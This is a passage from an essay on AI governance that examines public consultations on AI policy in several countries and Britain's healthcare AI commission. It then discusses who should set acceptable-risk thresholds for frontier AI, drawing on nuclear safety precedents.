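| Largest groups | Individuals 36%, firms 24% (of the 447 published replies) | Individuals 74%, firms 9% | Academics 58%, private sector 25% |
| What officials showed afterwards | A response linking some comments to actions | A report that mentioned the consultation but not its influence | A final plan with the same structure as the draft |

None of the three governments publicised its call for comments widely. American officials announced theirs in an executive order, in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. They asked nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry put its call on its website and posted it on social media five days before the deadline. It didn't attach the draft plan, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Only one of the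 73 replies came from someone classed simply as an individual.

Australia did the most to consult the public. Besides collecting written submissions, it held an online town hall with 345 people and 11 roundtables with 204 more, though it didn't release the attendees' names. The Robodebt scandal may also have helped. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on this automated scheme, which had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare.

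The problem with the 510 replies is that the people who sent them selected themselves. Aaronson and Moreno stress that less than 1 per cent of each population replied, which is true but a poor test of how well the replies represent the public. One per cent of Australians would be about 260,000 people, far more than officials could usefully read, and a well-drawn sample of 1,500 would represent the country better. Britain's debate on GM crops collected more than 36,000 forms and still gave a badly skewed picture of what the public thought about the benefits.

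### Did officials use the replies?

Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told the researchers that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. A small team could read 73 replies in six days, but the ministry marked no changes in the final plan, so nobody who replied could tell whether their comment had affected it.

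It is harder to tell whether public comments changed policy in the American case. In July 2024 the agency that ran the consultation advised against restricting open models for the time being. The 81 anonymous individuals who commented had argued strongly for openness, so the advice matched what they wanted. But the agency didn't explain how any of the comments had shaped its advice, and it might have reached the same view without them. As with the GM crops that Bayer withdrew, the match between the outcome and what people asked for is not evidence that their input made a difference.

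Australia's government published an interim response in January 2024, five months after its deadline. The government summarised what people had said, set out what it would do, and answered some submissions individually, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards, and linked this decision to submissions calling for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, and they give Australia the same rating as Colombia. This seems harsh, because a government that publishes its reasons lets people see which arguments it accepted, and it has no duty to adopt the views of those who chose to write in.

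Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Poor publicity may therefore explain only part of the low turnout, since people who expect officials to ignore them have little reason to work through 52 sub-questions.

### A commission of experts that also asked the public

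Britain tried a more elaborate design for AI in healthcare. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. This healthcare commission was an advisory body of clinicians, regulators and AI specialists, including experts from Microsoft and Google, according to Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*. It collected views in several ways:

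- an open call for evidence, which drew 761 responses in about six weeks;
- workshops in which 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York heard from experts and deliberated;
- online focus groups with 26 people whom consultations often miss, namely young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability;
- an open online meeting that 363 people joined, with 180 questions submitted.

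Public and industry respondents to the call for evidence disagreed sharply about how strict the rules should be. MHRA's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026) shows that 77 per cent of the patients and members of the public who answered thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65 per cent of industry respondents thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. On data governance and privacy, 82 per cent of the public group considered the rules insufficient, compared with 37 per cent of industry. These respondents also chose themselves, so the figures can't show what patients in general think.

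The split became less visible when officials summarised it. In the public group, 35 per cent wanted a complete overhaul of the rules and 34 per cent wanted significant reform short of that. The engagement report from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare includes these mixed views in its text, but it lists as a key finding that all groups support significant reform rather than a complete redesign. According to the report, the main question is how to combine safety and trust with innovation, not whether to regulate AI more tightly, although more than three-quarters of the public respondents had said that the rules were too loose.

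The commission could reasonably defend giving the workshops more weight than the call for evidence, because it found that views became more nuanced when people had time to consider real examples and trade-offs. But then it should have said that the workshops led it to discount what the public respondents wanted, instead of describing a consensus that included them.

### Did the recommendations follow what people said?

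The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) states that they respond directly to the views the commission heard. Readers can partly check this against Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, which summarises what the workshop participants wanted.

| What workshop participants wanted | What the commission recommended |
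|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring after a tool comes into use | Continuous monitoring in real use |
| Power for regulators to step in when problems emerge | Stronger enforcement, including fines |
| Stricter rules for riskier tools | Lighter oversight where evidence shows that the risk is low |
| Accuracy and human oversight first, speed second | Early use of new models under close supervision, with fuller authorisation later |

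The first three rows match well, but industry had asked for some of the same things. The trade body techUK had called for monitoring suited to AI systems that change, and for a fast track for low-risk tools. When the commission published the results of its call for evidence in June, techUK found that six of the ten main findings matched its own submission. It later wrote in *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that the September recommendations had turned this agreement into concrete proposals. When citizens and companies want the same thing, a recommendation for it doesn't show which of them the commission listened to.

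In the fourth row, participants valued speed as a way to cut waiting times, but only once a tool's accuracy and human oversight were assured. The commission proposes something like learner plates for new models, so that British patients can be the first in the world to use them while doctors and regulators are still gathering evidence. This reverses the participants' order, at least for the first patients. It may still be defensible, because participants also wanted a tool to perform at least as well as the relevant clinician in a real-world setting, and regulators can't measure that without letting some patients use it. The commission could have found out whether participants would have accepted this argument by taking the proposal back to them.

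The questions on which the groups disagreed are the best test of influence, and the results are mixed. The commission sided with the public on tougher enforcement and with industry on lighter treatment of low-risk tools. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission recommended that the health department bring the relevant organisations together to make sure patients harmed by an AI tool have access to redress. This leaves the hardest part for later. Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's account mentions new limits on companies' use of patient data, although many public respondents were angry about it. Data protection falls largely under other laws, so the MHRA may have had little power to act. If so, officials should have told people about this limit before asking for their views.

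The public also had no say over the aim of speeding up the NHS's use of AI, which was already in the title of the MHRA's launch announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. People could influence the conditions under which hospitals adopt AI, but nobody asked them whether the health service should adopt it more slowly. An elected government is entitled to set such an aim, but it can't then cite the consultation as public support for it.

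### What does "accepted all 44" mean?

On 6 October the government accepted every recommendation, as Bone (2026) reported in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*. French ministers, by contrast, weakened or dropped many of the proposals from their country's climate convention. But the two bodies were very different. The MHRA created the healthcare commission, supplied its staff and promised from the start to act on its advice, and the agency's chief executive led one of the commission's working groups. Recommendations written that close to government were unlikely to contain much that ministers would refuse.

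Accepting a recommendation also doesn't change policy by itself. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the government's response makes no immediate change to the law. The response sets ten priorities for the next year, with timetables for some of the work. President Macron promised to take forward nearly all of the French convention's proposals, so counting promises would have overstated the convention's effect on policy.

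The MHRA says the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Most of them probably just answered a survey. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) describes a survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 health service staff, carried out in August and September 2025, when the commission had either not yet been announced or had barely begun. Such a survey is useful and more representative than an open call, but answering a questionnaire about technology is a much weaker form of participation than deliberating about regulation over several sessions, as 78 people did.

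A future commission could make its use of public input much easier to check by publishing draft recommendations before the public workshops, then a final version with each change marked and explained. For each question that divided the groups, it could also say whose view it followed and why. Colombia happened to publish both a draft and a final version, so outsiders could tell that the structure hadn't changed.

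### Can losers come to trust a decision?

Nine organisations praised the healthcare recommendations in the MHRA's press release. Their praise is weak evidence of what the millions of patients who never heard of the commission think, especially those who will dislike its results. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they didn't get their way "losers' consent". It is the most useful measure of perceived legitimacy, because winners have a reason to be satisfied with almost any procedure.

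In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether AI tools could make people more willing to accept a vote they had lost. In the study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them. Before voting, some participants had given an AI system a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions. Some also saw a map of other participants, arranged by how strongly the system predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on people across the range of opinion to hear recordings of them describing their experiences.

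Among people who had not been interviewed, seeing the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the map trusted the decision more than about 76 per cent of those who didn't. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34 standard deviations, though the true effect could be close to zero. Participants' support for the policies hardly changed, so the map seems to have raised trust among people on the losing side without persuading them that they had been wrong.

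Being interviewed made people feel more heard, but it also seems to have made losing harder to accept. Among those who had given an interview, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had invested more in the process reacted more strongly when the decision went against them. Members of the French climate convention, who graded the government's response harshly, may have reacted similarly. But the comparison between interviewed and other participants is less reliable than the one for the map, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The interviewed participants had to come back a week later, while the others were newly recruited.

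The experiment is a limited guide to AI policy. The proposals concerned workplaces, not dangerous models. The hiring law was imaginary and nobody's wages depended on the result, so participants gave up nothing by saying they would abide by it. All the participants had also voted, even those who gave no interview and saw no map, so the experiment did not test how citizens respond when they first hear of a decision on the news.

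### When the suspicious people were right

Fulay and colleagues had to invent the results to make sure that everyone lost. They also chose which profiles each person saw on the map so that average support there matched the false result. Each person therefore saw mostly people who disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage. The recordings were of real people, and an ethics board had approved the study.

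In interviews afterwards, some participants who had seen no map correctly called the process a black box or suspected that someone had rigged it. One person who had seen the map wondered whether the percentages were real, then decided the profiles were genuine after hearing their own voice among them. The people who saw more of the process trusted it more, although what they saw had been chosen to mislead them.

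This is an unusually clear example of people accepting a process that didn't deserve it. A developer or a government could do the same thing on purpose, by showing citizens a moving selection of voices that favours a decision it has already made. The remedy is to let outsiders check how the organisers chose the voices and counted the votes. Without such checks, a rise in trust could come from skilful presentation just as easily as from a fair procedure.

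### How much does the procedure matter if people dislike the outcome?

Since every participant lost, Fulay and colleagues couldn't compare the effect of the procedure with the effect of winning. Peter Esaiasson and other Swedish political scientists made that comparison in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), using many experiments, some with imagined decisions and some with real ones. They found that a fair procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision, but that liking the outcome matters far more. They concluded that governments can achieve fairly little by changing their procedures. One participant in the American study said that when a vote went their way, someone must have listened.

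A citizens' panel can raise acceptance simply by recommending a more popular policy. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who like a decision accept it, as do 40 per cent of those who dislike it. If half the population likes the decision, 60 per cent accept it overall. If a panel then recommends a policy that 70 per cent like, acceptance rises to 68 per cent, even if nobody cares that a panel was involved. A government could have got the same result by using an opinion poll to choose the policy. To find the effect of the panel itself, researchers have to compare people who got the same outcome through different procedures.

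In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere describe an online experiment in which 3,102 people in Belgium read about decisions made either by politicians in the usual way or after a mini-public (a panel of citizens) had given its advice. Political support tended to be higher with a mini-public than without one if the government adopted all its recommendations, but was lower if the government adopted none.

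That finding should worry the companies and governments that have held forums on AI and then done nothing visible with the results. It may also tempt them to convene panels only on questions where they expect a convenient answer. A government could avoid both problems by promising to reply publicly to each recommendation, with reasons, though the Belgian experiment doesn't show how much a good explanation would make a refusal easier to accept.

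Experiments of this kind probably overstate how much a panel matters in practice, because every participant has just read about the panel. Most people never hear of a consultation or a mini-public. If learning about a panel raised acceptance among losers from 40 to 50 per cent, but only one loser in ten learned about it, acceptance among all losers would rise by one percentage point. Organisers who want people who took no part to accept a result would have to spend far more on telling them about it than the three governments spent on announcing their consultations.

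### Whom do people trust to judge AI?

People may also accept a judgment because they trust whoever made it, regardless of the procedure. But an April 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 62 per cent of US adults had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed shared each doubt.

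Trust also depends on which government is involved. Pew surveyed 25 countries later that year. In the median country, 53 per cent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. The United States and China build nearly all the most capable models, but fewer people abroad trust them to regulate AI than trust the EU, which is a good argument for an international body that neither country controls.

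People probably trust scientists more. In the survey before the Lausanne assembly, far more people trusted universities than technology companies to develop AI responsibly. But developing AI responsibly is a different task from regulating it or judging how dangerous it is, and small changes in a question can produce odd results. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, run by a University of Toronto institute. When asked who should regulate AI, respondents favoured the companies that develop it, yet only 21 per cent said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

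People who trust scientists in general may not trust a particular panel. Someone who trusts "independent scientists" is probably not picturing a panel like the UN Panel, which has members from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Pollsters could find out how much this matters by asking people whether they trust a named panel to judge the risks of AI, telling them who appointed and employs its members and who funds its work, and then asking again. The panel could reasonably claim to have earned people's trust if it held up, but a collapse would mean that they had trusted the panel only because they knew so little about it.

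## Who should set the acceptable level of risk?

Even a panel that everyone trusts can't call a model safe enough until somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. Engineers call this limit a risk acceptance criterion, and an operator must stop any activity that exceeds it or make the activity safer. Britain has had published criteria for nuclear power since 1988. Developers of frontier AI mostly write their own rules, which rarely state a level of risk.

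### How Britain put numbers on nuclear risk

Sir Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into plans for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. It ran from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. At the time, officials tended to leave judgments about the size of industrial risks to experts, some of whom thought the public couldn't understand the figures or only wanted to hear that there was no risk. Layfield thought evaluations of risk should be based on public opinion. He recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

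*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (Health and Safety Executive, 1988), which the regulator revised in 1992, distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, but keep it under review and reduce it where they can, while people who accept a risk take it more or less as it is.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
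|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Intolerable in all but exceptional cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, considering the cost of reducing it further |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable; the operator must keep up its precautions but need not pay for better ones |

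The regulator based these figures on risks that people already ran. The highest risk that large groups of workers in any industry ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000. The regulator made the public's limit ten times stricter, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home.

None of these comparisons shows that anyone consented to a reactor. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while a reactor's neighbours may have had no choice and may gain no more from it than anyone else. The Health and Safety Executive acknowledged that people demand much lower levels for risks that others impose on them, but it could not have established by measurement that "much lower" meant ten times lower.

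People could at least see the figures and challenge them. According to Hansard (1988), the public had about three months to comment, until 6 May 1988. The regulator's governing commission published the replies. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested two stricter figures. The regulator adopted one, a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for people living near new stations. It rejected the other, a limit on the average risk to a plant's workers, because the average depends on which workers one counts.

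This was a better response than most of the AI consultations got, but it had limits. The regulator adopted the stricter benchmark partly because new stations could broadly meet it anyway. The government had also approved Sizewell B before the public had any figures to discuss, as a question recorded in Hansard (1988) shows.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now does this work, still uses similar numbers. Its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), last revised in 2020, sets upper and lower targets of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year for the risk of death from accidents to a person off the site. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the upper target is 1 in 100,000 a year. In its guidance, ONR describes such targets as reference levels, not legal limits, and traces them partly to arguments made at public inquiries. ONR has put a 2026 edition of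 the principles out for consultation.

### What a capability threshold stands for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also said they would define thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The Paris summit passed without any government thresholds, so the companies' own safety frameworks filled the gap.

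Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers safety measures, and it stands in for a level of risk. A developer worried about biological weapons might set one like this:

1. It names a harm to prevent, such as an attack that kills thousands of people.
2. It works out how someone could use a model to cause that harm.
3. It picks the ability that would matter most, such as giving a novice "meaningful uplift" in making a pathogen, and makes this the threshold.
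4. It chooses tests and decides which results would show that a model has the ability.
5. It decides which safeguards a model above the threshold needs.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, many frameworks include a commitment to halt development if an ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

By the fifth step the developer has accepted some level of risk, usually without saying what it is. Suppose 50 people a year would try to make a pathogen. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success alone and a 1 in 1,000 chance with the model's help. The safeguards stop 45 of them from getting that help. Helping the other five adds 5 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.0045 expected attacks a year, or about one every 220 years. If 500 people would try, the model adds about one expected attack every 22 years, even though its ability, test results and safeguards are the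 same.

Developers can reasonably say in their defence that they can test a model but can't count would-be attackers. Raman and colleagues agree that capability often serves as a proxy for risk, though an imperfect one. But somebody should still state the level of risk that the threshold is supposed to represent, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it is too high. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that organisations in other industries usually choose their criteria for acceptable risk before they analyse the risk. A developer that leaves its criteria vague until the results arrive can adjust them to suit a model it already wants to sell.

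### Compared with what?

Some frameworks count only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the tools available today or whatever competitors have released. A later baseline makes the added risk look smaller.

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent, and a new model raises it by a tenth, to 1.1 per cent. The developer calls the increase small and releases the model, and the higher risk becomes the baseline for the next one. If each later model also raises the chance by a tenth, it reaches about 2.6 per cent after ten releases and about 6.7 per cent after twenty, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

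The Health and Safety Executive faced a similar problem in regulating nuclear reactors. It pointed out that the risk from a whole family of reactors matters, not just the risk from one. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across all the reactors in a modern programme would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had found it difficult or impossible to say how many reactors that allowed, and it went back to limiting the risk from each plant. Limiting the total risk from AI would be harder still, because nobody licenses the models one at a time.

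Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, is still the right measure for some decisions. If rival models could do everything Fable 5 could, withdrawing Fable 5 alone protected hardly anyone. But a government can't use marginal risk to decide how much risk the industry as a whole may impose. Developers could report both marginal risk and the total increase in risk since a fixed date, such as the start of 2023.

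### What twelve companies had written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for the highest possible standard, and weighted the criteria by importance. One researcher scored each part, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

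Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Scores for setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, were lower, from 3 per cent for three companies to 22 per cent for Meta. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall but only 23 per cent on risk tolerance.

Several companies set thresholds for the severity of harm, but none said what probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither threshold shows whether the company would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing such harm, or only one with a 1 in a million chance.

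One criterion was whether a company had consulted the public, or sought guidance from regulators, about how much risk is acceptable. Eleven companies scored 0 per cent. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for drawing on research and information shared in industry forums, which is not the same as consulting the public or regulators. So none of the 12 frameworks describes anything like the process Layfield recommended for nuclear power.

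The evaluation contains value judgments too. Consulting the public or a regulator counts for less than 1 per cent of the total score. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write the framework that came third, and they took their criteria from earlier work led by one of them. They also judged only published frameworks, and a company may do more in private than it promises. These limits make small differences between companies unreliable, but they hardly affect the zero scores for consultation, because anyone can check whether a framework mentions it.

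Companies revised several safety frameworks in 2026, weakening some of their promises. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided such pledges. Some companies made them depend on what competitors do. The seven experts who graded the companies for the index gave none of the safety frameworks more than a B−.

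Numerical thresholds for severity have become somewhat more common. Anthropic's separate compliance framework classifies harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage as large-scale. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same two figures, so in this case a legislature chose the numbers. But the law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such harm, without specifying how probable the harm must be.

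### Why the nuclear limit doesn't carry over

The nuclear limit on individual risk would allow far more deaths if governments applied it to frontier AI. Few people live close enough to a nuclear power station for their risk to approach the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If 500 people each faced that risk, the plant would kill one of them every 20 years on average. Frontier AI could endanger all 8 billion people alive, so the same limit would allow 800,000 expected deaths a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in 1,000,000 would allow 8,000.

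A limit on individual risk also does not depend on whether people would die separately or together. A technology that killed 800,000 people every year would pose the same risk to each person as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. But the second would carry about a 1 per cent chance of human extinction over a century, which many people would think far worse because nobody would be left.

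Criteria for large accidents take account of this, but applying them to extinction means extrapolating a long way. ONR's upper target for an accident that kills 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone could apply that figure to extinction unchanged, or tighten it in proportion to the number of deaths. If each death counts equally, killing 8 billion people is 80 million times as bad as killing 100, so the tightened limit would be 1 in 8 trillion a year.

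| Yardstick | Highest yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Target for accidents killing 100 or more, unchanged | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| "Broadly acceptable" level for one person | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Target for accidents killing 100 or more, scaled by deaths | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |

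The loosest standard for acceptable risk allows 800 million times as much risk as the strictest, and no experiment could show which is right. The choice depends on whether to limit each person's risk or the total risk, and on whether the loss of all future generations counts as an extra harm.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on the benefits. If AI saved a million lives a year through better medicine, 800,000 expected deaths would still leave a net gain. Some people would accept that trade, but others would object that the people who died had never agreed to it and might not be the ones the medicine would have saved. The Health and Safety Executive gave the example of a dam, which endangers the people living below it for the benefit of people further away.

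### Could anyone tell whether AI meets the limit?

Once a government had chosen a yardstick, it would need a probability to compare with it. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and from the ways those failures can combine. The actions of operators who misunderstand the state of a plant are much harder to predict. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that good design could keep such human factors from raising the chance of a large release more than tenfold.

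It was stricter about software. In 1992 it thought nobody could justifiably claim that a safety program would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times it had to act, and it required a simpler, hard-wired system as a backup. Those programs had one narrow job, whereas an AI model does many jobs for people who may be trying to make it fail. Forecasters also have no base rate for AI catastrophes.

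Whether AI falls within the nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on whose forecast is used. In 2023, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the worried experts put it at 20 per cent. Spread evenly over 77 years, these are yearly chances of about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 345. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the risk from AI would be well within the limit by the sceptics' estimate and almost 30 times the limit by the worried experts' estimate.

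But even the sceptics' figure is about 16 times the "broadly acceptable" level, so under the British scheme both groups should agree that developers must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, though they would disagree about whether developers must stop. That duty is also stricter than a marginal-risk clause in one respect, because a developer would have to adopt an affordable safeguard even if its competitors had not.

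### Who could choose the number?

**Developers** know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks. But they profit from a release, while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. So far, the law relies heavily on developers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models choose their own thresholds for acceptable risk and must justify them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Requiring a company to justify its threshold offers some protection, but it doesn't entitle the company to accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

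**Regulators** can compare risks across industries and explain a figure to the public, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive did. But the Executive could look up the risks that miners and drivers already tolerated. People have no settled habit of tolerating the risk of a global catastrophe, so an AI regulator would have to make a much larger moral choice with much less evidence to guide it, and would need a mandate to do so. Even the Executive left it to Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks.

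**Legislatures** have a mandate to set the acceptable level of risk, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. They can also weigh the dangers of AI against jobs, medicine and defence, which a safety regulator usually can't. But they tend to avoid stating how many deaths they would allow, and California's "foreseeable and material" standard leaves the hardest part, deciding which risks qualify, to others.

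A national legislature also answers only to its own voters. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if Congress accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, about 96 per cent of the people at risk would have had no vote. British officials faced a milder version of this problem with French reactors, because an accident at one could have affected southern England. Britain had no say over those reactors and treated the risk as one that already existed.

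**Panels of interested parties** bring together people who know what a rule would cost and who would have to live with it. The commission that oversaw Britain's safety regulator included nine members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. Raman and colleagues also want developers, governments, academics and civil society groups to set AI thresholds together. This approach suits factory safety, where employers and employees both have organisations to speak for them. No comparable organisation represents a farmer in Malawi or people not yet born, and a developer can afford to send better-prepared delegates than a charity can.

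Mini-publics could include people whom no organisation represents, and their members wouldn't need to please shareholders or win elections. But they would have to work with numbers far outside ordinary experience. To help people grasp 1 in a million, the British regulator suggested picturing one particular grain in a pound of sugar. A panel's answer might also depend on whether the organisers described the same limit as 1 in 10,000 per person or as 800,000 deaths a year. The organisers could show each half of the panel a different description first. If the two halves answered differently, the panel should discuss why before recommending anything.

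**An international agreement** is the only one of these options that could cover most of the people at risk. But governments differ in how cautious they want to be, and those that host the leading developers can refuse to sign. Countries can also promise a threshold and then not produce one, as happened after the 2024 pledge in Seoul. And a government's signature is weak evidence of what people want if it doesn't allow them to vote.

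These bodies could do different jobs. A legislature could choose the standard for acceptable risk after a mini-public had considered the alternatives and said which it preferred and why. A regulator could then turn that standard into tests and safeguards, using evidence that developers would have to supply. This process would make the chosen level of risk much more legitimate than the current one, but only within one country. Governments that did this could at least publish their standards in the same form, so that people abroad could see what risk others were accepting for them and object.

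### Is a public number worth having?

A limit like 1 in a million implies that somebody can measure the danger that precisely. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, and a company facing such a limit could hire consultants to produce an estimate just below it. Officials might then approve a model because of a calculation that no one should have believed, which is a good reason not to use a catastrophe limit as a pass mark.

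Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance also makes it visible when a company weakens its standards. If a developer had changed its limit from "1 in 100,000 a year" in 2024 to "1 in 1,000" in 2026, everyone would have noticed, but a developer can interpret a word like "severe" more loosely without changing the text. With a number, people can also object to the value judgment itself, as Barnes did at Hinkley Point, without having to reconstruct it from a list of tests.

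Pass marks make more sense for things that testers can count. None of the 12 companies had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get around them succeed. Testers could check such a standard before each release. They would still have to agree on which attempts to include, and somebody would have to justify choosing 1 in 100 over 1 in 1,000, but everyone could see the figure they were arguing about.
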